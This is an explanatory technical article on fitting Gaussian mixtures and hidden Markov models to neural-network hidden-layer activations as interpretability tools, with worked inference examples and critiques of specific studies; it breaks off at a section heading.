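# Generative probabilistic models of hidden-layer activations as explanations of neural networks

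## Hidden-layer activity and probabilistic models of it

A generative probabilistic model of hidden-layer activations is a probability distribution that researchers fit to the numbers a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Its purpose is to describe this activity compactly. Most such models have a small set of latent states, which are unobserved categories that each make some patterns of activity likely and others unlikely. Hidden Markov models, the best known type, date from the 1960s and were long used in speech recognition. Researchers began applying such models to neural networks much more recently, and it is still unclear how far they explain a network rather than only summarise it.

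### Layers, activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input, such as an image coded as numbers, into an output through a series of layers. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. According to the primer in *DeepBase* (2018), the usual function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Together, a layer's activations form its activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

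Sequences need a little more machinery. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, to the current element and to its own hidden vector from the step before. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

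h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other positions; h′ is the stream after the attention output is added; and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, and there are many of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream for each token at each of its 32 layers, so a document of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million.

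### Why a record of activity is not an explanation

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a system that engineers already understand to test how useful a complete record of activity is. They logged every transistor and wire in a simulation of the Atari game console's 3,510-transistor chip as it ran three video games, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then applied standard neuroscience data analyses. These revealed plenty of structure, but not the organisation into registers, adders and an instruction decoder that electrical engineering students learn.

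In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made the same complaint about artificial networks. We have all the weights and can compute any activation, but nobody can explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. They think we lack a compact explanation. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but any short list of rules for Go leaves out a great deal that matters.

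Lillicrap and Kording also considered a hopeful analogy with gases. Nobody can describe a gas atom by atom, yet temperature and pressure predict its behaviour well, so perhaps a network has a middle level of description too. A latent state is an attempt at such a description. They doubted that this could work for complex tasks, because gas atoms are interchangeable and retain little of their history, while a network that recognises thousands of objects has stored thousands of particular facts, which no short description can hold. The objection seems right against a model meant to replace the network. It is weaker against a model that describes how activity is distributed over a narrow task or a single class of images, which is what most of the models here attempt.

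### Features, clusters and latent states

One way to shorten the record is to look for features, parts of the activity that stand for a recognisable concept. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space: the projection of an activation vector onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once. Its encoder converts an activation vector h into a longer list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds an approximation of h as a weighted sum of the directions. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the average over a large corpus of

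‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, penalises the use of many directions at once.

Clustering instead works on the whole vector. The K-means algorithm places K centres in activation space, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps. This gives each vector a single label, whereas an SAE describes it as a sum of several components. *MEME* (2020) clusters the hidden vectors of a recurrent network into "concepts" (sick, healthy and uncertain, in its illustration) and fits a function for each concept that predicts which concept comes next.

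The lecture notes in Ohio State University's *Neural Models of Sequential Data* distinguish discriminative models, which go from observations to hidden states, from generative models, which go from hidden states to observations. Given an assumed state, a generative model gives the probability of each possible pattern of activity. Bayes' rule then recovers the probable state from the observed activity.

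A generative model assigns a likelihood to a given set of activations, which is a number for how probable the model makes them. Two models with different numbers of states, or with and without links between layers, can therefore be compared on the same data and the same scale. A generative model can also be sampled. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, drew 50,000 artificial activation vectors from their model and measured how far the collection was from 50,000 real ones. A normally trained SAE can't be tested this way because it needs a real vector to start from. If a generative model has a state in each layer, the links between layers are part of the same distribution as the activity, so evidence from one layer changes the probable state of another. *MEME* has links between layers but none of these properties, so links alone do not make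 a model generative.

Luo and colleagues object that SAEs and similar methods build in strong assumptions about structure. The objection also applies to the simpler generative models, which assume a particular shape for the distribution of activations.

### Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models

The simplest generative model with latent states is the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clusters. Its density, in the notation of Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, is

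p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

where x is an activation vector, πₖ the weight of cluster k, μₖ its centre, and Cₖ its covariance, which sets how widely and in which directions the cluster spreads. To sample a vector, pick a cluster with probability πₖ and draw a point from its bell. To go backwards, divide one cluster's term in the sum by the whole sum; the result is the probability that x came from that cluster. K-means forces a choice at this point, and a mixture can leave a vector at 60 per cent one cluster and 40 per cent another.

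In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries per cluster. Researchers therefore restrict the matrix, either by letting each neuron vary independently or, as Shafran and colleagues do, by giving each cluster its own few directions of variation plus noise.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) connects vectors into a chain, whereas a mixture treats each one as a separate draw. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain HMMs with the example of inferring whether days were hot or cold from a diary of how many ice creams a man ate each day. An HMM has a set of states, a starting probability for each state, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the present one), and an emission distribution for each state, which gives the probability of an observation in that state. It assumes that the next state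 depends only on the present state and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. For hidden-layer activity, the observation is an activation vector, and the emission distribution is typically one Gaussian per state.

### What the randomness stands for

A trained network produces the same activations every time it receives the same input. A chatbot's answers vary because software draws each output token at random from probabilities that the network computes, but the activations for a given text do not vary. So a transition probability of 0.9 from state A in one layer to state A in the next cannot mean that the network takes that step in nine out of ten runs on the same input.

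State A in layer 1 groups together many inputs whose activation vectors differ in detail. The probability of moving from this state to state A in layer 2 is 0.9 because nine-tenths of those inputs produce a layer-2 vector that belongs to layer 2's state A. The spread of an emission distribution also comes from differences among inputs that the state does not distinguish.

The probabilities depend on the inputs as well as the network, so switching from holiday photographs to medical scans would change them even if the weights stayed the same. Adding states reduces the randomness, but in the limit each input has its own state and the model compresses nothing. There is also a mismatch that more data can't remove. In a plain layered network, the exact layer-1 vector determines the layer-2 vector, but the HMM assumes that only the state affects what comes next and that the detail within a state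 is irrelevant. That assumption may sometimes hold, but it needs to be checked.

### Chains over layers and chains over text

The steps of the chain can be layers. In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues fitted an HMM of this kind to an image classifier, with one latent state per layer. Because each layer has its own weights, each step needs its own table of transition probabilities. A state path summarizes how the network processes one input, from the first hidden layer to the decision.

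The steps can instead be positions in a sequence, with all observations taken from the same place in the network. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) uses the characters of a text as steps and the hidden vectors of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as observations. Other models use tokens or sentences as steps. A single transition table applies throughout the sequence, whatever its length. New input arrives at every step, so part of the randomness in a transition comes from uncertainty about what that input will be.

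A chain over layers follows the order in which the network processes one input, whereas a chain over tokens at a fixed depth of a transformer does not follow the order of computation. The vector at each position is computed from the layer below, where attention draws on all earlier positions, and not from the neighbouring vector at the same depth. A chain over tokens can still describe how the activity develops through a text, but its arrows do not correspond to steps in the network's computation.

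### A two-layer example

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, and a model assigns each layer one of two states, A or B. The state in layer 1 is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. From layer 1 to layer 2, the chain stays in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.8. For one input, the activity in layer 1 has density 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B, and the activity in layer 2 has density 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B.

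The prior probability of A at layer 2 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and that of B is 0.38. Multiplying these by the densities gives 0.062 for A and 0.152 for B. From layer 2 alone, B is more than twice as probable as A.

The whole chain has four possible state paths:

| Path | Start × layer 1 × transition × layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0270 |
| A, B | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.0120 |
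| B, A | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| B, B | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.0128 |

The paths that end in A add up to 0.0278 and those that end in B to 0.0248, so A is now slightly more likely than B at layer 2. The result reversed because the evidence at layer 1 strongly favored A, and A seldom leads to B.

Listing every path is feasible with two layers, but six layers of 40 states each have about 4.1 billion paths. The forward algorithm instead keeps one running total per state. After layer 1 the totals are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for B. The total for A in layer 2 is then (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.0278, as before. The final totals sum to 0.0526, the likelihood of this input's activity under the model. The number of steps grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of states, so the larger case takes 9,600 steps.

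The Viterbi algorithm makes the same sweep but keeps only the largest contribution at each point and records where it came from. Tracing these records back gives the single most probable path, which here is A, A. That path is more than twice as probable as the next most probable one, although the probability of A in layer 2 is only 53 per cent. A state path drawn as a single line doesn't show the alternatives, whose combined probability may be nearly as high.

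Activity in later layers also affects how probable each state is at an earlier layer. The forward-backward algorithm accounts for this with a second sweep, from the last layer to the first, which computes how probable the later activity is given each earlier state. It then multiplies the results of the two sweeps. In the example, state A has a probability of 88 per cent at layer 1 given that layer's activity alone, and 74 per cent once layer 2's activity is included.

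The probabilities above were given, but in practice researchers have to estimate them without seeing the states. The standard method is expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting from a guess at the parameters, the expectation step computes how probable each state and transition is for every input. The maximisation step then re-estimates the parameters as if those probabilities were counts. Suppose the input above were the only data. The paths that begin in A contribute 0.0390 to its total probability, of which the path A, A contributes 0.0270, so the new estimate for the transition from A to A is 0.0270 / 0.0390, or about 0.69, down from 0.9. The two steps alternate until the estimates barely change. For a Gaussian mixture, the procedure is the same without the transitions. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the result can depend heavily on the initial guess. Some researchers use other methods: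 Shafran and colleagues fit their mixtures by gradient descent, while Krakovna and Doshi-Velez drew states and parameters at random from their probable values.

To judge an estimate against a known answer one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q gives lower probability to outcomes that are common under P. If the true transition probabilities out of A are 0.9 and 0.1 and a fitted model has 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037 with natural logarithms. For a model with 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.368. Exchanging P and Q changes 0.368 to 0.511.

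### Kinds of evidence

People can fit any of these models to any network, and EM will return states even if the network's activity has none. The value of a fitted model therefore depends on how they have tested it.

The most common evidence comes from looking at the inputs that belong to each state and finding a name for them. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured text by the states of an HMM that they had combined with an LSTM, and saw one state for spaces, another for punctuation and word endings, and another for some of the vowels. Inspection like this suggests hypotheses, but people are good at finding names, and a state that can be named may play no part in the network's output.

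Predicting held-out activity or output is a stricter test. The same two researchers fitted a 20-state HMM to the hidden vectors of an LSTM and tested how well it predicted the next character in Shakespeare text not used for fitting. Its average log-likelihood was −2.74, where values nearer zero are better. A 20-state HMM fitted directly to the characters reached −2.50. The HMM fitted to the hidden vectors therefore captured little of what makes an LSTM good at prediction.

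Shared benchmarks test different methods on the same tasks, such as finding where a network holds a given piece of information or steering its output towards a given concept. Barez and colleagues argue that the field badly needs them, because researchers have tended to report different measures for each family of methods, such as reconstruction error for SAEs and how much of a behaviour is recovered for other methods. They also point out that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on downstream tasks. Winning a benchmark shows that a method is useful for that task, but not that the method's states are the network's own.

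Intervention tests a probabilistic model of activations more directly. The experimenter changes an activation inside the running network, for example by moving it from the centre of one state to the centre of another, and checks whether the output changes as the model predicts. A change in the output alone proves little, so the intervention has to test a specific prediction, with controls. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of three games. They noted that it would be absurd to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because these transistors serve simple, general functions such as addition.

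That absurdity was visible because the ground truth was known, and Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on understood systems before trusting them elsewhere. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, does this with small transformers trained on sequences from a four-state HMM, whose correct transition table is available for comparison. X reports predictive skill, recovery of the transitions and the effects of intervention separately, since success on one does not establish success on the others. The drawback is that networks with a known answer are tiny and artificial.

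All this evidence comes from running the network on samples of input. One could instead derive a distribution of activations from the weights, which determine how a distribution in one layer maps to a distribution in the next. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) sketches a partial step in this direction, called "activation modeling". This method trains a distribution over each layer's activations, with one penalty for inconsistency between consecutive layers' distributions and another for explaining the network property of interest poorly. The simplest example uses a Gaussian for every layer, which the paper says is far too crude for most of what networks do.

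## Fitting a hidden Markov model to a fully connected network

The first attempts to describe neural networks with hidden Markov models (HMMs) used recurrent networks, for which a chain over time was the obvious choice. *Hidden Markov model interpretations of neural networks* (Visser, 2000) contributed to a debate in psychology about "localist" networks, in which one unit stands for one thing. Advocates like these networks partly because they are easy to interpret, but many have a hidden layer that spreads each thing over several units. Visser proposed HMMs as a readable description of such networks.

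### Chains over time

In the thesis *Rules and associations*, Visser (2002) trained small recurrent networks on strings from an artificial grammar, a diagram of seven numbered nodes joined by arrows that each carry a letter. A random walk along the arrows spells out a string. The networks had three hidden units and learned to predict the next letter from a training string of 420,000 letters. At twelve points before, during and after training, Visser had a network generate 1,000 letters, drawing each one from the network's output probabilities and feeding it back in as the next input. He then fitted HMMs with more and more states to each of these texts until extra states stopped helping.

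Before training, the best HMM had three states. After training it had twelve, the same number as an HMM of the true grammar. An HMM emits letters from its states and the grammar emits them from its arrows, so the HMM needs roughly one state per arrow. Visser also compared entropies, which measure how unpredictable a text is. He estimated them by cutting the text into the shortest pieces that had not occurred before and counting the pieces. The entropy was 1.709 for the final HMM and 1.704 for the true grammar. The match in the number of states is more informative, because many different grammars could share an entropy.

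These HMMs were fitted to the letters the network produced, not to its hidden activations. Visser saw this as an advantage. Earlier researchers had divided the space of hidden vectors into boxes or K-means clusters, which meant choosing the boxes or the number of clusters beforehand. His procedure needed only the output, so it would work equally well on strings produced by people in learning experiments. However, two networks with the same output get the same HMM even if they work quite differently inside. Visser mentioned in a footnote that one could also record the hidden activity and link it to the HMM's states.

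Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did use the hidden vectors. On the other two texts, as on Shakespeare, their HMM predicted less well than an HMM fitted directly to the characters. On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text, the average log-likelihood per character was −2.58 for the HMM on hidden vectors, −2.28 for the HMM on characters and −1.72 for an LSTM with 20 units. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 13, 10 and 6 equally likely characters, respectively. On the source code of the Linux kernel, the two HMMs scored −2.74 and −2.55.

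The choice of 20 states may explain part of this. They chose 20 because 20 directions captured almost all of the variation in the LSTM's hidden vectors. But vectors that vary along 20 directions can occupy far more than 20 positions. If a vector could take just two positions along each direction, there would be about a million combinations, and an HMM with 20 states would have to merge nearly all of them.

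They had more success when they first trained an HMM on the text, then passed its state probabilities to the output layer of a small LSTM. This hybrid improved the Penn Tree Bank score from −2.22 to −2.06 with five LSTM units, but by only 0.01 with 20 units. However, the hybrid is a new network with a readable part, so it doesn't explain a network that is already trained.

### One state per layer

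A fully connected network that classifies images has no time steps, so Konforti and colleagues used its layers as the steps of the Markov chain. They published the method in a 2020 conference paper and extended it in a journal in 2023. Most of the paper is about convolutional networks, which need a different construction. In the fully connected case, the latent state s_ℓ of layer ℓ takes one of K values.

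To sample an artificial pattern of activity, first draw a state path from the starting and transition probabilities. Then, for every neuron d in layer ℓ, draw a number y from a Gaussian whose mean μ and standard deviation σ belong to that neuron and that state. Finally, replace y with zero if it is negative:

x = max(y, 0)

This last step copies the ReLU by replacing negative values with zero. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for many inputs and never outputs a negative number. An ordinary Gaussian cannot reproduce this, because it gives zero probability to any exact value and some probability to negative numbers. The cut-off version moves all the probability below zero to zero itself. With σ = 1, a modelled neuron outputs zero 31 per cent of the time if μ = 0.5 and 84 per cent of the time if μ = −1.

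The joint probability of the states, the uncut values and the observed activations is a product over layers:

P(x, y, s) = ∏_ℓ P(s_ℓ | s_{ℓ−1}) · P(y_ℓ | s_ℓ) · P(x_ℓ | y_ℓ)

The last factor only ensures that the activation equals y when y is positive and zero otherwise. The variable y is unobserved but easy to integrate out. A positive activation contributes the Gaussian density at that value, and a zero contributes the probability that y is at or below zero. The result is an ordinary HMM, so the forward, Viterbi and forward-backward algorithms apply unchanged.

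The model's diagonal covariance treats neurons as independent within a state, so the density of a layer's activity is a product of 1,000 factors, one per neuron. If each factor is 5 per cent larger under state A than under state B, the product is larger by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10²¹. A transition table that gives A probability 0.001 and B probability 0.9 favours B by a factor of only 900. In the previous section's two-layer example, evidence from one layer could outweigh evidence from the next because the densities were of similar size. With 1,000 neurons, that will seldom happen. Real neurons in a layer are also correlated, so the model counts much the same evidence many times and assigns far too high a probability to the states it infers.

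If this is right, choosing the best-fitting state in each layer independently nearly always gives the most probable path. The fitted HMM is then close to a separate clustering of each layer, plus a record of which clusters tend to follow which.

### Estimating the parameters

Konforti and colleagues fitted the model by online expectation-maximisation, which updates the parameters after each batch of images and so avoids a full pass through the data for every update. For every quantity that the maximisation step needs, the algorithm keeps a running average:

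new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · average over the batch

where α is a small number that sets how fast old batches fade. The new transition probabilities follow from these averages in the same way as in the two-layer example.

The means need more care because of the zeros. When a neuron outputs 0.8, its uncut value was 0.8. When it outputs zero, the uncut value could have been anything from zero down, and the algorithm fills in the value one would expect given the current parameters:

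μ − σ · φ(μ/σ) / Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. For a neuron with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 this comes to −0.64. Someone who skipped the correction and averaged the raw outputs would get a mean of about 0.70 for this neuron. With the correction the average returns to 0.5, as it should. The update for the standard deviation has a similar term, because a filled-in value is a guess and the model would otherwise underestimate the spread.

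### Six layers and 40 states

The test network had six layers, the first five with 1,000 neurons each. Konforti and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars, trucks and frogs, and gave every layer 40 states. With about seven million weights, the network was small even for 2020, and the same paper used much larger convolutional networks in its other experiments. Results from this network are not direct evidence of how a present-day language model behaves.

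They ran the Viterbi algorithm on an image's activations to find its state path. They then drew each state on the path as a "decision junction" by taking all the images in that state, labelling each with the state it went to in the next layer, and plotting them on the two-dimensional projection that best separates the labels. They put the three images closest to each group's centre next to that group.

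Their main example is a car that the network classified as a truck. In the third layer, the car was in a state from which images like it usually moved to either a car state or a truck state. It moved to a truck state and stayed in truck states until the output. They explain the error by noting that the photograph shows the car from behind, at an unusual angle, and that its rear looks like the front of a truck. The supplement has a second example, from a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A nine with an open top stayed in states for nines for two layers, then moved to a state for fours between the third and fourth layers.

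Both examples are plausible, but there are only two, and the explanation in each comes from looking at the picture. The plots may also be misleading. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 40 states have 1,250 images each on average. With a thousand neurons, a projection has so much freedom that it could separate 1,250 points almost as neatly if they had been assigned to two groups at random. A clean gap at a junction is therefore weak evidence that the network treats the two groups differently, unless the gap also appears for images that weren't used to choose the projection.

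The results for the whole collection are stronger. Konforti and colleagues measured the distances between the centres of the 40 clusters in each layer and listed the clusters by their most common class. In the first two layers the resulting tables show little order. In layers 3 to 5 blocks appear, as clusters with the same dominant class move closer together. Their conference slides give the average share of a cluster's images that belong to its dominant class:

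| Layer | Share from the dominant class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 5 | 100% |

Most of the sorting into classes shows up between layers 2 and 4. By layer 4, there are about four states for each class, and the state carries little information beyond which class the network will choose.

The clusters probably reach 100 per cent purity because they consist of training images, as they do in the paper's definition for convolutional layers. A network this large can learn to classify its training images almost perfectly. Fully connected networks usually misclassify about four in ten unseen CIFAR-10 images, and each misclassified image would lower the purity of its cluster. If the clusters do consist of training images, the table describes how the network groups images it has already learned, and the figures for new images could be quite different in the last layers.

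### Does one layer do the memorising?

The journal version, *SIGN* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2023), reports that in fully connected networks a single middle layer does most of the memorising, meaning that the network gets particular training examples right without learning anything that carries over to others. The jump in purity in the middle of the network, shown in the table above, fits this claim but can't establish it, because purity also rises when a network learns what trucks look like in general. Separating the two explanations would require comparing training images with unseen ones at each layer to find where the two groups start to differ.

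*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* reached a different conclusion. It defines memorisation as correct prediction of atypical training examples and locates it in a small set of neurons scattered across layers. The evidence includes a comparison of how much memorised and ordinary examples contribute to each layer's gradients. Rewinding provides further evidence by returning a layer's weights to an earlier point in training and checking which examples the network still gets right. Most layers were redundant for memorisation, and those that contributed were generally not the last ones.

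Both findings indicate that memorisation does not happen mainly in the final layers. Rewinding seems the better way to test whether it is confined to one layer, because it tests which weights the network needs. Clusters show where the effect of memorisation becomes visible, which could be a later layer than the one responsible. For instance, a few neurons in layer 2 could store an odd example whose activity joins the right cluster only in layer 3. Each state also averages over 1,000 neurons, which makes the contribution of a few hard to detect.

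### How much the model can hold

Each state in a 1,000-neuron layer has a mean and a standard deviation for every neuron, so 40 states require 80,000 numbers. The transition table to the next layer adds 1,600. The network has a million weights between the same two layers. For the five large layers together, the HMM has about 406,000 numbers, compared with some seven million weights.

This is a real compression, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the network and the HMM do different jobs. The network's weights turn an image into an answer. The HMM can assign a path to an image only after the network has produced the activations, so it summarises the network's activity and could not replace the network.

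A path holds much less information than the model does. Each state is one of 40, so it carries at most log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. A path through five layers is one of about 102 million and carries at most 26.6 bits. Recording only which of a layer's 1,000 neurons are silent can take up to 1,000 bits.

Twenty-seven bits would still be enough to give every training image its own path, since distinguishing 50,000 images takes about 16 bits. Fitted paths probably carry fewer bits than the maximum, because some transitions are much more common than others. If each state led with equal probability to only four states in the next layer, a path would carry at most 5.3 + 4 × 2 = 13.3 bits. Identifying the class would take 3.3 of those bits, leaving at most ten for other information about how the network processed the image.

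### When clusters break the chain

The exact activation vectors of a plain layered network satisfy the HMM's assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. Clusters of these vectors may violate the assumption, because clustering discards detail that the network keeps.

Suppose four inputs are equally common: a dark car (1), a light car (2), a dark truck (3) and a light truck (4). Three layers pass on this information unchanged. In layers 1 and 3, the vectors for the two cars are close together, and so are those for the two trucks. In layer 2, the vectors for the two dark vehicles are close together, and so are those for the two light ones. With two states per layer, clustering gives {1,2} and {3,4} in layers 1 and 3, but {1,3} and {2,4} in layer 2.

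| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dark car | car | dark | car |
| 2, light car | car | light | car |
| 3, dark truck | truck | dark | truck |
| 4, light truck | truck | light | truck |

In the network, the state in layer 1 determines the state in layer 3. Half of the cars are dark and half of the dark vehicles are cars, so every entry in both estimated transition tables is one half. The states in layers 1 and 3 are therefore independent under the fitted chain. It generates the path car, dark, truck as often as car, dark, car, although the network never produces the first. The true distribution has four paths with probability 1/4 each, and the chain has eight with probability 1/8 each. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the chain is one bit, because the chain loses the information about whether the vehicle is a car or a truck.

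More data would not help, since the tables are already correct for each pair of neighbouring layers. Four states per layer fix the model, because each input then has its own state and every transition is certain. In general, though, the model needs 2ⁿ states per layer to keep track of n independent yes-or-no properties that the network carries from layer to layer, so 40 states are enough for only five properties. Each state could instead depend on the two before it, but a table for three layers with 40 states each has 64,000 entries, which is more than the number of training images available to estimate them.

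Fitting all the layers together, as Konforti and colleagues did, should reduce the problem, because clusters that line up from layer to layer make the activity more probable under the model. With 1,000 neurons per layer, however, the fit within each layer outweighs the fit between layers so heavily that the effect is likely to be small.

Neither the 2020 paper nor its supplement tests the assumption for the CIFAR-10 network. A simple test would take all the images in one state of layer 3 and check whether their layer-2 states help to predict their layer-4 states. Some apparent dependence will turn up by chance, because there are so many combinations of states and so few images in each, so the test would also need to repeat the prediction with the layer-2 states shuffled among those images. If the real states help more than the shuffled ones, the chain has lost information that the network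 kept.

### Reading a path

A fitted path is useful for diagnosis because it reduces 5,000 activations to five labels, each attached to a set of images that the network processed similarly. If a network confuses cars with trucks, a researcher can collect the misclassified cars and see which other images were grouped with them. This may point to a gap in the training data, such as too few cars photographed from behind.

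It is much harder to tell where the network went wrong. In the CIFAR-10 network, a third of a typical layer-3 cluster comes from classes other than the dominant one, and by layer 4 almost none does. A misclassified image is therefore unlikely to look misplaced before layer 4 but certain to look misplaced from then on, so almost every error will seem to happen between layers 3 and 4, whatever caused it. The car's rear may have resembled a truck from the first layer on, with evidence building up until the image crossed a boundary between clusters. The handwritten nine gives better evidence of where the error happened, since it was grouped with other nines in the first two layers and then left them. Even there, a different number of states or a different random start might change the layer at which it leaves, and refitting the model a few times would show whether it does.

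Testing whether the junction affects the network's answer requires changing the activity there. Among the images that share the car's state in layer 3, some go on to a car state and others to a truck state. The test would subtract the truck group's mean layer-3 vector from the car group's, add the difference to the misread car's layer-3 vector, and run the remaining layers. If the path identifies the junction correctly, the answer should change to "car", while a random change of the same size should usually leave it at "truck". Repeating the experiment in layer 2 would show whether the effect is specific to layer 3.

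## Graphs of local activity clusters in image classifiers

A convolutional network keeps the spatial layout of an image, which a fully connected network treats as one long list of numbers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at every location. The output is a grid with an activation vector at each location. In the fourth block of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the grid has 28 × 28 = 784 locations, and each vector has 512 numbers. A location's receptive field is the patch of a lower layer that feeds into it.

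A single state per layer suits such a network poorly because different locations in an image can show different things, such as a dog and the grass around it. Konforti and colleagues therefore gave each location its own hidden variable, which made exact inference in the HMM intractable. A layer with 784 locations and 100 possible states at each has 10¹⁵⁶⁸ combined states, and the forward algorithm would have to compute a sum for every one. Splitting a model into parts that barely interact can often avoid this problem, but here the overlapping receptive fields of neighbouring locations link nearly all the variables.

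### Visual words

They fitted a separate Gaussian mixture to each layer of interest, rather than one model to the whole network. The data are the activation vectors from every location in every training image, and all locations share the same K clusters. They assigned each vector to its most probable cluster. They called each cluster a visual word and a layer's set of clusters its dictionary. One word might contain image patches with vertical stripes, and another might contain patches of fur. The output layer's clusters are fixed rather than fitted. There is one per class, centred on the output that gives that class a probability of 1, so the "pineapple" cluster contains the images that the network classifies as pineapples.

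To link the layers, Konforti and colleagues ran a validation set through the network and counted N(k, k′), the number of times lower word k′ appeared in the receptive field of upper word k. Dividing N(k, k′) by the total for k gives P(k′ | k), the chance that a position picked at random from the receptive field of k holds k′.

The method builds the dictionaries before it computes the counts, so activity in one layer never changes which word a vector in another layer belongs to, whereas in the HMM it could. The dictionaries and tables also don't define a distribution over the network's activity, because a lower location lies in several receptive fields at once and the tables don't specify how several upper words jointly determine the word there. One can sample a single vector from a layer's mixture, but not a consistent pattern of activity for the network.

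The tables also average over positions within the receptive field. A table linking a dictionary of 450 words to one of 1,500 has 675,000 entries, and separate tables for just nine positions would have about six million in total. Because of the averaging, the model does not represent spatial arrangement, so a face with its eyes below its mouth would give the same counts as an ordinary face.

### Scoring a word

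A dictionary of hundreds of words per layer is too big to read, so the method needs a way to pick the lower words that best account for an upper one. Take an upper word s at one location, and let t₁, …, tₙ be the lower words in its receptive field. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁, …, tₙ | s) · P(s) / P(t₁, …, tₙ)

Konforti and colleagues simplify this with two assumptions. Given s, the words at different positions are independent of each other, which turns the first factor into a product. The words are also independent when s is unknown, which does the same for the denominator. Taking logarithms and collecting repeated words gives

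log P(s) + Σₜ Qₜ · log( P(t | s) / P(t) )

where Qₜ is the number of times that word t occurs in the receptive field. Each lower word contributes one term to the sum, and that term is its score:

score(t) = Qₜ · log( P(t | s) / P(t) )

Suppose s is a word for bicycle wheels. A lower word for thin spokes occurs 30 times in the receptive field. It normally fills 3 per cent of positions, but 12 per cent of those under a wheel, so its score is 30 × log(0.12 / 0.03) = 41.6, using natural logarithms. A word for grey road surface occurs 100 times. It normally fills 25 per cent of positions and only 30 per cent of those under a wheel, so its score is 100 × log(0.30 / 0.25) = 18.2. The word for spokes scores higher, although it occurs less than a third as often, because it is much more specific to wheels.

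If the scores come from the same images as the counts, their sum over all lower words, divided by the number of positions, is the KL divergence D(P(· | s) ‖ P(·)), which measures how far the mix of words under s departs from the usual mix. Choosing the words with the highest scores therefore selects those that contribute most to this divergence.

The independence assumptions are badly wrong for images. Neighbouring vectors in a convolutional network depend on overlapping patches of the picture, so they tend to belong to the same word, and the score counts similar evidence several times. If the 30 spoke vectors were clumped enough to amount to ten independent observations, their score would be 13.9. The road surface would then score higher than the spokes, if its occurrences were spread out enough to keep their full weight.

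The assumptions also conflict with each other. If s makes some lower words more common, then finding one of them makes s more likely, which makes finding another more likely. So words that are independent given s will generally not be independent when s is unknown. The resulting error can be large. Suppose the wheel word has a prior probability of 1 in 1,500, whose logarithm is −7.3. Adding the two scores gives a total of 52.5, but the logarithm of a probability can't be above zero. The score is a reasonable way to rank words, but it doesn't measure how probable they make the word above.

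### Searching from the answer down

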